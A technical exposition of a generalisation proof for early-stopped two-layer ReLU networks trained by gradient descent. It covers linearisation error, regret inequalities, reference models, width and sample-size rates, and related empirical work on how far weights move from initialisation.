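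Under the logistic loss, a small error in the score causes only a small relative error in the risk. If two models' scores differ by at most $\tau$ on every input, their risks differ by a factor of at most $e^\tau$, or about 11% for $\tau=0.1$. When the risk is close to zero, the absolute error is therefore also small. Ji and colleagues use this to show that much narrower networks are enough when the data are nearly noise-free.

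The count above holds for one fixed input. It extends easily to the $n$ training inputs, because it fails for each of them with only a small probability. The population risk also depends on inputs outside the sample, which earlier proofs of this kind did not control. Ji and colleagues cover the set of all inputs of length at most 1 with a fine grid, chosen independently of the random weights. They apply the bound at every grid point, then show that few units switch between an input and the nearest grid point. For 10 features and a million units, the grid has about $10^{75}$ points. The bound depends on that number only through its logarithm, about 173, so extending it to all inputs weakens it by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$.

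### Generalisation of the linearised network

The distance also limits how well the network can fit noise. A standard way to measure this is Rademacher complexity. Replace the labels with random signs $\epsilon_k=\pm1$, find the function in the class that matches them best, and average its correlation with the signs over many draws. For linearised networks within distance $B$ of the start, this average satisfies

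$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E\max_{\|W-W_0\|\le B}\sum_{k=1}^n\epsilon_k\left\langle\nabla f(x_k;W_0),\,W-W_0\right\rangle\;\le\;\frac Bn\,\mathbb E\left\|\sum_{k=1}^n\epsilon_k\nabla f(x_k;W_0)\right\|\;\le\;\frac{\rho B}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because each gradient has length at most $\rho$, so the sum of $n$ gradients with random signs typically has length at most about $\rho\sqrt n$ instead of $\rho n$. The untrained network's scores do not appear in the bound because their average correlation with random signs is zero. The bound depends on the radius of the ball but not on the network's width. For $\rho=1$, $B=5$ and 10,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.05.

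Bounding the gap between population and empirical risk also requires a limit on the largest possible loss. A crude limit would grow as a power of the width, but the grid argument reduces this growth to logarithmic. Ji and colleagues' final bound is of order $\rho B\,d^{3/2}/\sqrt n$, times logarithmic factors.

The bound's constants are far too large for numerical use. With 10 features, a million units, $\rho=1$ and $B=5$, the explicit bound drops below 1 only at around $10^{13}$ examples. Ji and colleagues argue that such bounds need not be vacuous, but their calculation uses only the leading ratio $R/\sqrt n$. They trained linear models on frozen random features to separate pairs of MNIST digits until this ratio was about 0.5. The test risk was about 0.01 for telling 1 from 5 and 0.08 for telling 3 from 5. These results support the bound's scaling with distance, but not its numerical value.

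Ji and colleagues apply this bound in three steps. They replace the network with its linearisation on the training sample, bound the gap for the linearised network, and then return to the real network on the whole population. The last step requires control over inputs outside the sample.

The detour avoids a difficulty with bounding the network directly. For ordinary linear prediction with weight vectors within $B$ of some $w_0$, about $B^2/\epsilon^2$ examples are enough for accuracy $\epsilon$, whatever $w_0$ is and however many weights there are. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) proves that this does not extend in general to a matrix of weights whose outputs pass through an arbitrary Lipschitz function (one whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in its input). In that setting, limiting the distance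 from a nonzero $W_0$ does not guarantee learning from a number of examples independent of the network's size. The paper does prove a size-independent bound for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, which excludes ReLUs, but leaves open whether smoothness is necessary.

*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives bounds for two-layer networks with any Lipschitz units, including ReLUs, that grow only logarithmically with width. They use a path norm, which multiplies the weights along each path from input to output, instead of the Frobenius norm. In the paper's experiments, the bounds were below 1 even for networks with far more weights than examples. The generalisation step may therefore not need linearisation, but Ji and colleagues' analysis of gradient descent still does.

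### Low risk and small movement together

The proof must still show that gradient descent reaches a low empirical risk before the weights have moved far. The basic inequality in the previous section proves this for convex risks. Ji and colleagues adapt the argument to ReLU networks with a regret inequality, which compares the risks along the whole training path with the risk of a fixed alternative $Z$.

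Let $\widehat R^{(s)}(V)$ be the empirical risk at weights $V$ when every hidden unit keeps the switches it has at $W_s$. The scores are then linear in $V$, so this frozen risk is convex and smooth. At $V=W_s$ it has the same value and gradient as the true empirical risk, so update $s$ is also an ordinary gradient step on the frozen risk. The argument behind the basic inequality therefore applies to each update separately. For $\eta\le4/\rho^2$, it gives

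$$\|W_s-Z\|^2-\|W_{s+1}-Z\|^2\;\ge\;2\eta\left(\widehat R^{(s)}(W_{s+1})-\widehat R^{(s)}(Z)\right).$$

Let $D=\|W_0-Z\|$ be the distance from the start to the alternative. Adding up all $t$ updates cancels the intermediate distances and leaves the regret inequality:

$$\|W_t-Z\|^2+2\eta\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\widehat R^{(s)}(W_{s+1})\;\le\;D^2+2\eta\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\widehat R^{(s)}(Z).$$

This holds at any distance from the start, but it involves $t$ different frozen risks, one for each update, and these may differ greatly far from the start. Close to the start, few units have switched, so all the frozen risks agree with the true risk up to a factor near 1. For simplicity, we treat these risks as equal in the next steps and write $\widehat R$ for all of them. The full proof keeps track of the factors.

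Many treatments drop the term $\|W_t-Z\|^2$, since it is never negative. Keeping it is what links low risk to small movement. Suppose first that gradient descent stays within $2D$ of its start for all $t$ updates. Dropping the term and dividing by $2\eta t$ shows that the average risk along the path is at most

$$\widehat R(Z)+\frac{D^2}{2\eta t},$$

so at least one iterate does this well.

Now suppose that gradient descent leaves this ball, and let $W_T$ be the first iterate outside it. By the triangle inequality,

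$$\|W_T-Z\|\;\ge\;\|W_T-W_0\|-\|W_0-Z\|\;>\;2D-D=D .$$

The squared distance on the left of the regret inequality is then larger than the one on the right, so removing both leaves an average risk up to update $T$ that is below $\widehat R(Z)$. Gradient descent has therefore matched the alternative by the time it leaves the ball. Either way, some iterate within $2D$ of the start, or at most one step beyond, has an empirical risk of at most $\widehat R(Z)+D^2/(2\eta t)$. For $D=5$ and a training time $\eta t$ of 1,000, the extra term is 0.0125.

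The argument works for any $Z$ close enough to the start, so we can compare gradient descent with the weights that minimise this expression. The expression is the ridge objective with penalty $1/(\eta t)$, except that it penalises distance from $W_0$ instead of from zero. Richards and Kuzborskij reach a similar expression for smooth hidden units without freezing any switches. In their setting, the downward curvature of the empirical risk near the start is only of order $1/\sqrt m$, so the non-convexity adds terms that vanish as the network widens.

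One nearby iterate with low risk is not enough, because a rule that selects the iterate with the lowest empirical risk may pick one further away. Ji and colleagues therefore use the regret inequality again, this time discarding the risks on the left:

$$\|W_t-Z\|^2\;\le\;D^2+2\eta t\,\widehat R(Z).$$

If $D=5$, the training time is 1,000 and the reference weights have a risk of 0.5, the limit keeps the weights within 32 of $Z$ and 37 of their start. If the risk is 0.001 instead, they stay within about 10 of their start. On nearly noise-free data, the limit can therefore stay small for a long time. On noisy data, it grows with the square root of the training time, because the population risk of any fixed reference model is at least the Bayes risk, which is positive.

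The bound is loose because the discarded risks would nearly cancel those on the right-hand side while the network fits the sample no better than $Z$ does. The actual distances could therefore be much shorter.

### How far trained networks move

In practice, the distance from initialisation grows with the number of training examples, $n$. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, updating on one example at a time. They stopped when the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a wide margin. The distance grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, or at about $n^{0.35}$ when they used squared loss instead.

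Growth of this kind weakens bounds based on distance but does not necessarily make them useless. A term of the form $B/\sqrt n$ still shrinks if $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, but at $B\propto n^{0.4}$ it shrinks only as $n^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data. The measured test error fell much faster, as $n^{-0.43}$, and halved with five times the data.

Published bounds for deep networks did worse, because they also multiply the norms of all the layers together. Nagarajan and Kolter found that two such bounds grew roughly as $n^{0.68}$ with the sample size $n$. With batches of 32 examples, the bounds fell as $n^{-0.23}$. For a network with a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, which is closer to the one Ji and colleagues study, the bounds barely changed with $n$, while the test error fell as $n^{-0.35}$.

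Measuring distance from a better centre than the initial weights would not solve the problem. Two networks trained from the same initial weights on different samples ended up far apart, and the distance between them grew with $n$ much as the distance from the initial weights did. Nagarajan and Kolter also construct problems in which the trained model predicts well, yet any bound that controls the difference between training and test error in both directions, for all the models that training produces, is nearly vacuous. They note that such bounds may still work when training includes explicit regularisation. Early stopping also restricts the set of possible models, so these examples do not rule out the guarantees for early-stopped networks.

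Part of the growth comes from the randomness of small batches. *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* (Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart, 2023) measured the change in the weights relative to their initial size at different sample sizes and noise levels, defining the noise level as the step size divided by the batch size. When the noise was high enough to matter, the relative change grew as a power of the sample size, with exponents between about 0.3 and 0.6. At low noise, one fully connected network on MNIST had an exponent of only about 0.1. Ji and colleagues analyse gradient descent on the full sample, which has no batch noise, so the steep growth measured in 2019 may overstate the problem in their setting.

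None of these experiments tests early stopping directly, because training always continued until the network fitted nearly all its data. The closest evidence is in Nagarajan and Kolter's other 2019 paper. They randomised some of the labels and found that the weights had to move further to fit noisier labels, especially with larger samples. We would expect this if stopping closer to the initial weights prevents some memorisation.

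### The NTK region and feature learning

The NTK region is the set of weights around $W_0$ at which the linearisation is accurate. Staying inside it is not enough to prevent overfitting, because in a very wide network the region also contains weights that interpolate the training data. On noisy data, Ji and colleagues therefore stop training earlier, while the weights are still within a smaller ball around $W_0$.

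The region can grow with width, but only slowly. The ReLU bound above stays constant if the distance grows as $m^{1/8}$ at a fixed temperature. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2024) allows reference weights at a distance of order $m^{1/(6L+4)}$ for smooth networks with $L$ hidden layers. This is $m^{1/10}$ for one hidden layer and $m^{1/16}$ for two.

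In feature learning, the hidden units change to respond to the patterns that matter for the task. A proof confined to the NTK region cannot describe much of this, because it works by showing that nearly every unit responds to the same inputs as it did at random initialisation. Such a proof can only establish what a linear model on those random features could also achieve. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis stops before feature learning begins.

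When networks learn features, the distance their weights move also scales differently with width. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) multiplies the network's output by a factor $\alpha$, which plays the same role as the temperature. In lazy training, the weights moved by a fraction of about $1/(h\alpha)$ of their initial norm, where $h$ is the width. That norm is proportional to $h$, so the distance does not depend on the width. In feature training, with $\sqrt h\,\alpha$ held fixed, the fraction shrank only as about $1/\sqrt h$, so the distance grew as $\sqrt h$. In a wide enough network, this distance exceeds any limit that is independent of width or grows as slowly as $m^{1/8}$.

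This restriction can greatly increase the number of examples and updates that a guarantee requires. In the XOR problem, each input is a list of $d$ random signs and the label is the product of two of them. Taheri and colleagues cite guarantees for the NTK region that require on the order of $d^2$ examples and $d^2$ updates. They prove that a network with squared hidden units can learn the problem from about $d$ examples in roughly $\log d$ updates, if it is trained by stochastic gradient descent with a step size equal to the width. For $d = 1{,}000$, before constants and logarithmic factors, that is 1,000 examples instead of a million, and about 7 updates instead of a million. Steps of this size move the weights far outside the region where the linearisation is accurate.

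## How is an early-stopped network proved to reach the lowest possible risk?

The main theorem of Ji and colleagues bounds the excess risk of a two-layer ReLU network by comparing it with a simpler reference model. The proof places a copy of the reference model close to the network's random initial weights. It then shows that gradient descent does about as well as this copy on the training sample, and extends the result to new data. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) describes the classical division of test error into approximation, optimisation and generalisation. The bound has a term for each, plus corrections for the network's finite width.

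### The procedure and the reference model

The theorem assumes that inputs have length at most 1 and allows any label noise. Training changes only the inner weights $W$, with step size $\eta=4/\rho^2$. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4 and the gradient of the score has length at most $\rho$, so the frozen risk from the previous section has curvature at most $\rho^2/4$. The step size is the inverse of this bound.

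The iteration budget is $t=1/(8\epsilon_{\rm gd})$, where $\epsilon_{\rm gd}$ is the optimisation accuracy. An accuracy of 0.005 therefore means 25 updates. The procedure then selects the iterate

$$W_{\le t}=\arg\min\left\{\widehat R(W_i)\;:\;i\le t,\;\|W_i-W_0\|\le R_{\rm gd}\right\},$$

which has the lowest empirical risk among those within the stopping radius $R_{\rm gd}$. The radius may be infinite, in which case only the iteration budget limits training.

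The reference model is a network of infinite width whose switches stay where the random start put them:

$$f(x;\overline U)=\mathbb E_{v}\left[\overline U(v)^\top x\;\mathbb 1[v^\top x\ge0]\right].$$

Here $v$ is a standard Gaussian vector, and the indicator $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For every possible initial weight vector $v$, the model has a unit that is active when $v^\top x\ge0$ and then applies the weights $\overline U(v)$ to the input. The model does not depend on the training sample, so it cannot achieve low risk by memorising labels.

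Its size $R$ is the largest of 4, $\rho$ and the greatest length of any $\overline U(v)$. $R$ must be at least 4 because one update can move the weights by $\eta\rho=4/\rho$, and the proof requires this distance to be at most $R/\rho$.

Since half of all units are active on any given input, the model's score cannot exceed $R/2$. To output a probability of 0.99, which corresponds to a score of 4.6, the model needs an $R$ of at least 9.2.

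The coin from the first section has a very small reference model. Ji and colleagues append a 1 to each input to allow constant scores, then divide by $\sqrt2$ to keep the length at most 1. For every $v$, let $\overline U(v)$ be the vector with 3.92 in the last coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Every input then gets the score $3.92/(2\sqrt2)=1.39$, the ideal score $\ln4$. The reference model has no excess risk, and $R=4$.

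### The bound

For any reference model of finite size, and any stopping radius of at least $R/\rho$, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-25\delta$

$$R(W_{\le t})-R^*\;\le\;K+\left(e^{\tau_1+\tau_0}-1\right)R(\overline U)+e^{\tau_1}R^2\epsilon_{\rm gd}+e^{\tau_1}(\rho B+R)\,\tau_n .$$

$R^*$ is the Bayes risk, $R(\overline U)$ is the population risk of the reference model, and $K=R(\overline U)-R^*$ is the reference model's excess risk. $R$ on its own still denotes the size. The three errors $\tau$ have the following orders, leaving out logarithms and powers of the input dimension $d$.

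| Error | Order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Linearisation, $\tau_1$ | $\rho B^{4/3}/m^{1/6}$ | Hidden units that switch on or off during training |
| Sampling, $\tau_0$ | $\rho+R/m^{1/4}$ | Imitating an infinite network with $m$ random units |
| Generalisation, $\tau_n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | Training on a sample instead of the population |

The effective radius $B$ limits how far the selected weights can be from their start:

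$$B=\min\left\{R_{\rm gd},\;\frac{3R}{\rho}+\frac{4e}{\rho}\sqrt{t\left(e^{\tau_0}R(\overline U)+R\tau_n\right)}\right\}.$$

The second expression comes from the regret inequality and holds even when nobody sets a radius.

The first two terms of the bound make up the reference model error. $K$ is the loss the network would have if it matched the reference model exactly, and the second term is the loss added by matching it imperfectly. The second term is a product because errors in the score multiply the logistic risk, as in the previous section.

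The third term, the optimisation error, is at most $D^2/(2\eta t)$, as shown in the previous section, where $D$ is the distance from the start to the comparison weights. With $D=R/\rho$ and the theorem's step size and update budget, this bound equals $R^2\epsilon_{\rm gd}$. For the coin, the bound is $2/t$, so reducing it to 0.01 takes 200 updates.

The last term, the generalisation error, depends on the distance $B$ and the size $R$ because the proof passes between sample and population twice, once for the trained network and once for the copy of the reference model.

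The theorem holds for every reference model, and the training procedure does not use a reference model when the stopping radius is infinite. The network therefore has the best guarantee that any reference model can give. A larger reference model may have a smaller $K$, but its size increases the other terms in the bound.

### Placing the reference model near the random start

As in the previous section, the copy of the reference model shifts each initial weight vector $w_j$ by $a_j\overline U(w_j)/(\rho\sqrt m)$ and so lies within $R/\rho$ of the start. Its linearised score is

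$$f(x;W_0)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\overline U(w_j)^\top x\;\mathbb 1[w_j^\top x\ge0].$$

The second part is an average over $m$ random draws, and its expected value is the reference model's score.

In the coin example with 10,000 units, the share of units active on a given input is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The average is then 1.39, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The untrained network's score $f(x;W_0)$ adds a larger error, with a standard deviation of up to 0.07 when $\rho=0.1$. Only a lower temperature can reduce this error.

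The sampling error bounds both deviations for all inputs at once. For one fixed input, the average over units is accurate to order $R/\sqrt m$, but extending the bound to inputs between grid points weakens it to order $R/m^{1/4}$.

### Approximating any conditional probability

So far the bound compares the network with a reference model, whose excess risk $K$ could be large. To reach the Bayes risk, the proof needs reference models of finite size that make $K$ as small as desired. The ideal score at an input $x$ is the log-odds $\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is the true probability of the label $+1$. This function can be infinite and can jump at any number of places. Ji and colleagues deal with these problems in three steps, using a tolerance $\tau$ equal to a quarter of the target for $K$ (and at most one half).

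1. They limit the probabilities to the range from $\tau$ to $1-\tau$, which makes the log-odds finite. This raises the risk by at most $2\tau$.
2. They replace the resulting function with a continuous one. Lusin's theorem guarantees that a bounded measurable function agrees with some continuous function except on a set of inputs with as little probability as one likes. If the set is small enough, the risk rises by at most another $\tau$.
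3. They approximate the continuous function to within $\tau$ everywhere by a reference model of finite size. A change of $\tau$ in the score changes the logistic loss by at most $\tau$.

The total is at most $4\tau$. For a target of 0.04, the tolerance $\tau$ is 0.01, the scores lie between $-4.6$ and 4.6, and the exceptional set may have probability up to 0.0019.

The third step uses a construction that Ji, Telgarsky and Xian (2019), in *Neural tangent kernels, transportation mappings, and universal approximation*, adapted from Barron's 1993 work on approximation by neural networks. A Fourier transform writes a function as a weighted sum of cosine waves. Each wave is in turn a sum of many small steps, since for $z\ge0$

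$$\cos z=1-\int_0^\infty\sin(b)\,\mathbb 1[z\ge b]\,db .$$

A step at $w^\top x = b$ is the switch of a hidden unit with weights $(w,-b)$ on the extended input. The function is therefore a weighted sum of switches, so it has the same form as the reference model.

The reference model averages over Gaussian weight vectors, however, so each weight in the sum must be divided by the Gaussian density. That density is tiny far from the origin, so the quotient can be very large there. The 2019 construction avoids this by smoothing the target with a narrow Gaussian, then rescaling its frequencies to suit the initial weights and cutting off the highest ones. The resulting $\overline U(v)$ has bounded length, and its only nonzero coordinate is the one that multiplies the appended constant.

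The size bound that Ji and colleagues give in that paper is finite but can be very large. It contains the factor $(\sqrt d/r)^{5(d+1)}$, where $r$ is a distance over which the target score changes by no more than the permitted error. With $d=10$ input features and $r=0.1$, this factor is about $10^{82}$. The bound covers every continuous function with that $r$, so particular targets may need far less, as the coin does. The paper leaves open how far the bound can be tightened.

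The growth of $R$ matters because a smaller excess risk generally requires a larger reference model. The theorem shows that the excess risk can become arbitrarily small for any distribution on bounded inputs, but the rate depends on how fast $R$ must grow for that distribution.

### From logistic risk to probabilities and labels

The first section stated the inequalities that link excess risk to calibration error and classification error, and each has a short proof. If the true probability at an input is $p$ and the network's modelled probability is $q$, its expected logistic loss there is $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$. The lowest possible value occurs at $q=p$. The difference between the two is

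$$p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

the binary Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. The excess risk is exactly the average of this divergence over inputs.

The divergence is at least $2(p-q)^2$ by Pinsker's inequality. Averaging this bound over inputs gives an excess risk of at least twice the calibration error.

The predicted label differs from the best rule's only where $p$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of one half. Each such difference raises the error rate by $|2p-1|$, which is at most $2|p-q|$ because one half lies between $p$ and $q$. The average of $|p-q|$ is at most the square root of the average of $(p-q)^2$. The excess classification error is therefore at most twice the square root of the calibration error, and squaring this bound gives the last inequality in the chain.

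The constants 2 and 1/2 cannot be improved in general. For example, if the true probability is 0.55 everywhere and the network assigns just under 0.5, the excess risk is 0.00501, while twice the calibration error and half the squared excess classification error are both 0.005.

Because of the square root, a strong guarantee about labels requires a very small excess logistic risk. An excess logistic risk of 0.01 limits the root-mean-square error in the probabilities to 0.07, but limits the excess error rate only to 14 percentage points. To limit the excess error rate to 2 percentage points this way, the excess logistic risk must be at most 0.0002.

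Wu and colleagues use the same chain for early-stopped linear logistic regression. They assume that some weight vector gives the true probabilities exactly, so one fixed comparison model attains the Bayes risk. For the ReLU network, no finite-size model may do this, so the proof needs a sequence of approximations.

### Width and sample size in three settings

Ji and colleagues apply the theorem in three settings, aiming in each for an excess risk of order $\epsilon$. They set $\epsilon_{\rm gd}=\epsilon$, which gives $t=1/(8\epsilon)$ updates, and treat $R$ as a constant except in the width for easy data. The table omits logarithms and the input dimension.

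| | Easy data | Noisy data, known radius | Noisy data, no radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | $m^{-1/8}$ | $m^{-1/8}$ |
| Effective radius | $R$ | $R/\rho$ | $\sqrt t/\rho$ |
| Width | $R^8$ | $1/\epsilon^8$ | $1/\epsilon^{40/3}$ |
| Width at $\epsilon=0.1$ | $R^8$ | $10^8$ | $2\times10^{13}$ |
| Examples, as stated | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| Examples the bound requires | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^3$ |

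Data are easy in this sense if some reference model of moderate size has a population risk of at most $\epsilon$, which is possible only if the labels have almost no noise. The product $t\,R(\overline U)$ is then at most 1/8, so the effective radius stays of order $R$ without a stopping radius. A width of $R^8$ keeps the linearisation error constant, which is enough because this error multiplies a risk of at most $\epsilon$. If the errors were added to the risk instead, the linearisation error would have to fall to $\epsilon$, and the width would rise to $R^8/\epsilon^6$, which is a trillion times larger at $\epsilon=0.01$.

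This recovers an earlier result from *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019), which assumed that a reference model of size 1 gives every example a score with the right sign and a margin of at least $\gamma$. That result needed a width of order $1/\gamma^8$, times logarithms of the sample size and the target error. Multiplying the reference model by $\ln(1/\epsilon)/\gamma$ raises every correct score to at least $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, which brings the logistic risk below $\epsilon$. The new theorem then requires a width of $R^8=(\ln(1/\epsilon)/\gamma)^8$, which has the same power of the margin but more logarithms. Its assumption is weaker, since the reference model may give a few examples scores with the wrong sign.

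The claim that the errors are constant at a temperature of 1 is too loose, because the bound has a logarithm in an exponent. In Theorem A.13, which gives explicit constants, the sampling error is at least $6\rho d\ln(emd^2/\delta)$. For $d=10$ features, $m=10^6$ units, a temperature of $\rho=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is over 1,400, and the bound multiplies the reference risk by $e$ to that power. Lowering the temperature to about $1/(d\ln(md/\delta))$ fixes this. The required width then grows by a factor of about $d^2$, up to logarithms, but its dependence on $R$ doesn't change.

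On noisy data, every reference model's risk is at least the Bayes risk, so the linearisation and sampling errors must both shrink to order $\epsilon$. Ji and colleagues describe this case as one in which $K$ is large for every reference model, but then their bound could not fall to order $\epsilon$. The risk $R(\overline U)$, rather than $K$, has to stay large.

Suppose first that we know the size $R$ of a good reference model and set the stopping radius to $R/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the temperature. The sampling error is then about $\rho$ and the linearisation error about $R^{4/3}\rho^{-1/3}m^{-1/6}$. Lowering the temperature reduces the sampling error but raises the linearisation error. Setting $\rho=m^{-1/8}$ makes both of order $m^{-1/8}$, so a width $m$ of order $1/\epsilon^8$ brings them to order $\epsilon$.

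The proof as written needs a stopping radius larger than $R/\rho$, because it uses iterates up to $2R/\rho$ from initialisation, or one step beyond, which a radius of $R/\rho$ could exclude. A radius of $3R/\rho$ fixes this without changing any of the rates.

These rates omit large powers of $R$. With $\epsilon_{\rm gd}=\epsilon$, the optimisation error is $R^2\epsilon$, so reducing it to $\epsilon$ takes $R^2/(8\epsilon)$ updates. The required width becomes $R^{32/3}/\epsilon^8$ and the sample size $R^2/\epsilon^2$. Even for the coin, where $R=4$, the width at $\epsilon=0.1$ rises from $10^8$ to about $3\times10^{14}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

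Without a stopping radius, the effective radius on noisy data grows as $\sqrt t/\rho$, and the linearisation error is of order $t^{2/3}\rho^{-1/3}m^{-1/6}$. With $t$ of order $1/\epsilon$ and the temperature kept at $\rho=m^{-1/8}$, this error is of order $\epsilon^{-2/3}m^{-1/8}$, which falls to $\epsilon$ at a width of $1/\epsilon^{40/3}$. The theorem allows a smaller width, because the temperature at this width is $\epsilon^{5/3}$, which is lower than the sampling error requires. Setting $\rho=\epsilon$ reduces the width to $1/\epsilon^{12}$.

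The stated sample size of $1/\epsilon^2$ is too small in this third setting. The generalisation error contains the product $\rho B\tau_n$. Without a radius, $\rho B$ grows as $\sqrt t$, while $\tau_n$ falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so the product is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac tn}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{\epsilon n}} .$$

With $n=1/\epsilon^2$, this is $\sqrt\epsilon$ rather than $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound on the excess risk would be of order 0.1 with 10,000 examples, and lowering it to order 0.01 would take a million. In general, a bound of order $\epsilon$ requires $n$ of order $1/\epsilon^3$.

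Theorem A.13 contains the same product, and the proof of the consistency result also gives $\sqrt{t/n}$. Ji and colleagues' NeurIPS version repeats the $1/\epsilon^2$ figure. The mistake affects the rate but not consistency, which only needs $t/n$ and the other errors to go to zero. This bound requires $1/\epsilon^3$ examples, but that is not a proven minimum, so a sharper proof might show that fewer are enough.

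### Evidence on the size of the reference model

The guarantee is useful only if real data have a good reference model of moderate size. The MNIST experiment in the previous section tested this, because linear models on frozen random features approach the infinite-width reference model as the width grows.

Ji and colleagues report test errors of 0.01 for the easier pair of digits and 0.08 for the harder one, but they write them with the symbol for logistic risk, so the figures are probably not error rates. If they are risks, the error rates are at most 1.4% and 11.5%, because a misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least $\ln2$. Adding the ratio $R/\sqrt n$, about one half, to the risks gives 0.51 and 0.58. Both sums are below 0.69, the risk of assigning probability one half to every image, but they leave out the bound's constants and logarithms.

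The experiment shows that linear models on frozen features can separate these digits with moderately sized weights, and that the harder pair has a higher risk at the same ratio. It did not train the network's hidden units, so it does not test whether early-stopped gradient descent matches the reference model. The digits are also easy data, because few of them have ambiguous labels.

Even there, the required width would be impractical. The MNIST training set has about 12,000 images for each of these pairs. If the experiment used all of them, a ratio of one half gives an $R$ of about 55, and $R^8$ is about $8\times10^{13}$ hidden units.

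## What breaks when the stopping radius and the iteration budget grow without coordination?

The bound in the previous section is useful only while the effective radius $B$ stays small relative to the sample size and the width. Ji and colleagues warn that, if the Bayes risk is above zero, the bound can blow up when the stopping radius $R_{\rm gd}$ and $1/\epsilon_{\rm gd}$ go to infinity "in an uncoordinated fashion". The iteration budget is $t=1/(8\epsilon_{\rm gd})$, so the warning applies to training for many updates with little or no limit on how far the weights can move.

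The theorem fixes the step size at $4/\rho^2$, so the warning does not concern it. One update moves the weights by at most $4/\rho$, which changes any score by at most 4, whatever the temperature. A lower temperature therefore means larger steps in the weights but not in the scores. A later section covers limits in which the step size shrinks.

### How the effective radius grows

The effective radius is the smaller of $R_{\rm gd}$ and the distance that the regret inequality allows. Without a stopping radius, the effective radius grows as $\sqrt t/\rho$ on noisy data, because no reference model's risk is below the Bayes risk. For the coin, whose reference model has size 4 and risk 0.50, the theorem's formula gives a $\rho B$ of about $12+7.7\sqrt t$ if $\tau_0$ and $\tau_n$ are negligible, which is 89 after 100 updates and 781 after 10,000. The copy of the reference model lies within $4/\rho$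 of the start, so the proof soon allows far more movement than is needed to reach it.

On the coin problem, each update raises the regret inequality's upper bound on the squared distance by about $4/\rho^2$. The bound keeps growing because the reference model never fits the noisy labels.

By the theorem's definition, $B$ grows as $\sqrt t/\rho$, and Ji and colleagues use this rate in their consistency proof. Their remarks on the theorem instead give the rate as $t^{2/3}/\rho$, but the power $2/3$ belongs to the linearisation error, which contains $B^{4/3}$.

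Substituting $B=\sqrt t/\rho$ into the error terms, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the input dimension, gives

$$\rho B\,\tau_n\approx\sqrt{\frac tn},\qquad \tau_1\approx\frac{\rho B^{4/3}}{m^{1/6}}\approx\frac{t^{2/3}}{(m\rho^2)^{1/6}} .$$

Doubling the number of updates requires twice as much data to keep the generalisation term constant. It also requires 16 times as many hidden units to keep the linearisation error constant if the temperature is fixed, or about 40 times as many if the temperature follows $\rho=m^{-1/8}$.

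The generalisation term can grow without limit while the theorem still applies, but the linearisation error is capped by the assumption $\tau_1\le2$. The proof needs this assumption to bound the distance from the start by induction. If every earlier iterate lies within $B$ of the start, few units have switched and the frozen risks agree up to a factor of at most $e^2$. The regret inequality then implies that the next iterate is also within $B$. If $B$ is too large for the width, the frozen risks may differ by more than this factor, and the induction step no longer follows.

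The bound stops being informative well before that point. On the coin, assigning a score of zero to every input gives an excess risk of 0.19. The reference model error, $(e^{\tau_1+\tau_0}-1)\times0.50$, exceeds this once $\tau_1+\tau_0$ passes 0.33. With a million hidden units and $\rho=m^{-1/8}$, the formula for $\tau_1$, even without its constants and logarithms, reaches 0.33 after two or three updates and reaches 2 after about 38 updates.

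### One limit at a time

If the stopping radius is fixed and only the iteration budget grows, the bound is safe. $B$ cannot exceed $R_{\rm gd}$, and the optimisation error $R^2/(8t)$ goes to zero. Further training adds iterates to select from, but the generalisation bound already covers every point in the ball. With $R=4$, $\rho R_{\rm gd}=12$ and a million examples, the generalisation term is about $(12+4)/1{,}000=0.016$ whether training runs for a hundred updates or a billion.

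However, a fixed radius limits how well the network can do, even with unlimited data. The theorem covers only reference models of size up to $\rho R_{\rm gd}$, and some distributions need larger ones. Suppose $\rho R_{\rm gd}=4$ and the true probability of the label $+1$ is 0.99 everywhere. A reference model of size 4 has scores of at most 2, so its modelled probability is at most 0.88 and its excess risk is at least 0.09. More data or training does not remove this error from the bound.

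Part of this floor is a real limit on the network. Moving the weights by $R_{\rm gd}$ changes a score by at most $\rho R_{\rm gd}$. If the initial scores are negligible, the network's scores stay below 4 and its probabilities below 0.982, so its excess risk is at least 0.002. The other 0.088 of the floor comes from the proof's choice of reference models.

The sampling error contains a term of order $\rho$, so the temperature $\rho$ must go to zero for the bound to reach the Bayes risk. But reference models have size at least 4 by definition, so the radius $R_{\rm gd}$ must be at least $4/\rho$, which grows as the temperature falls. If the radius stays fixed, the theorem eventually covers no reference model. The product $\rho R_{\rm gd}$ can stay fixed instead.

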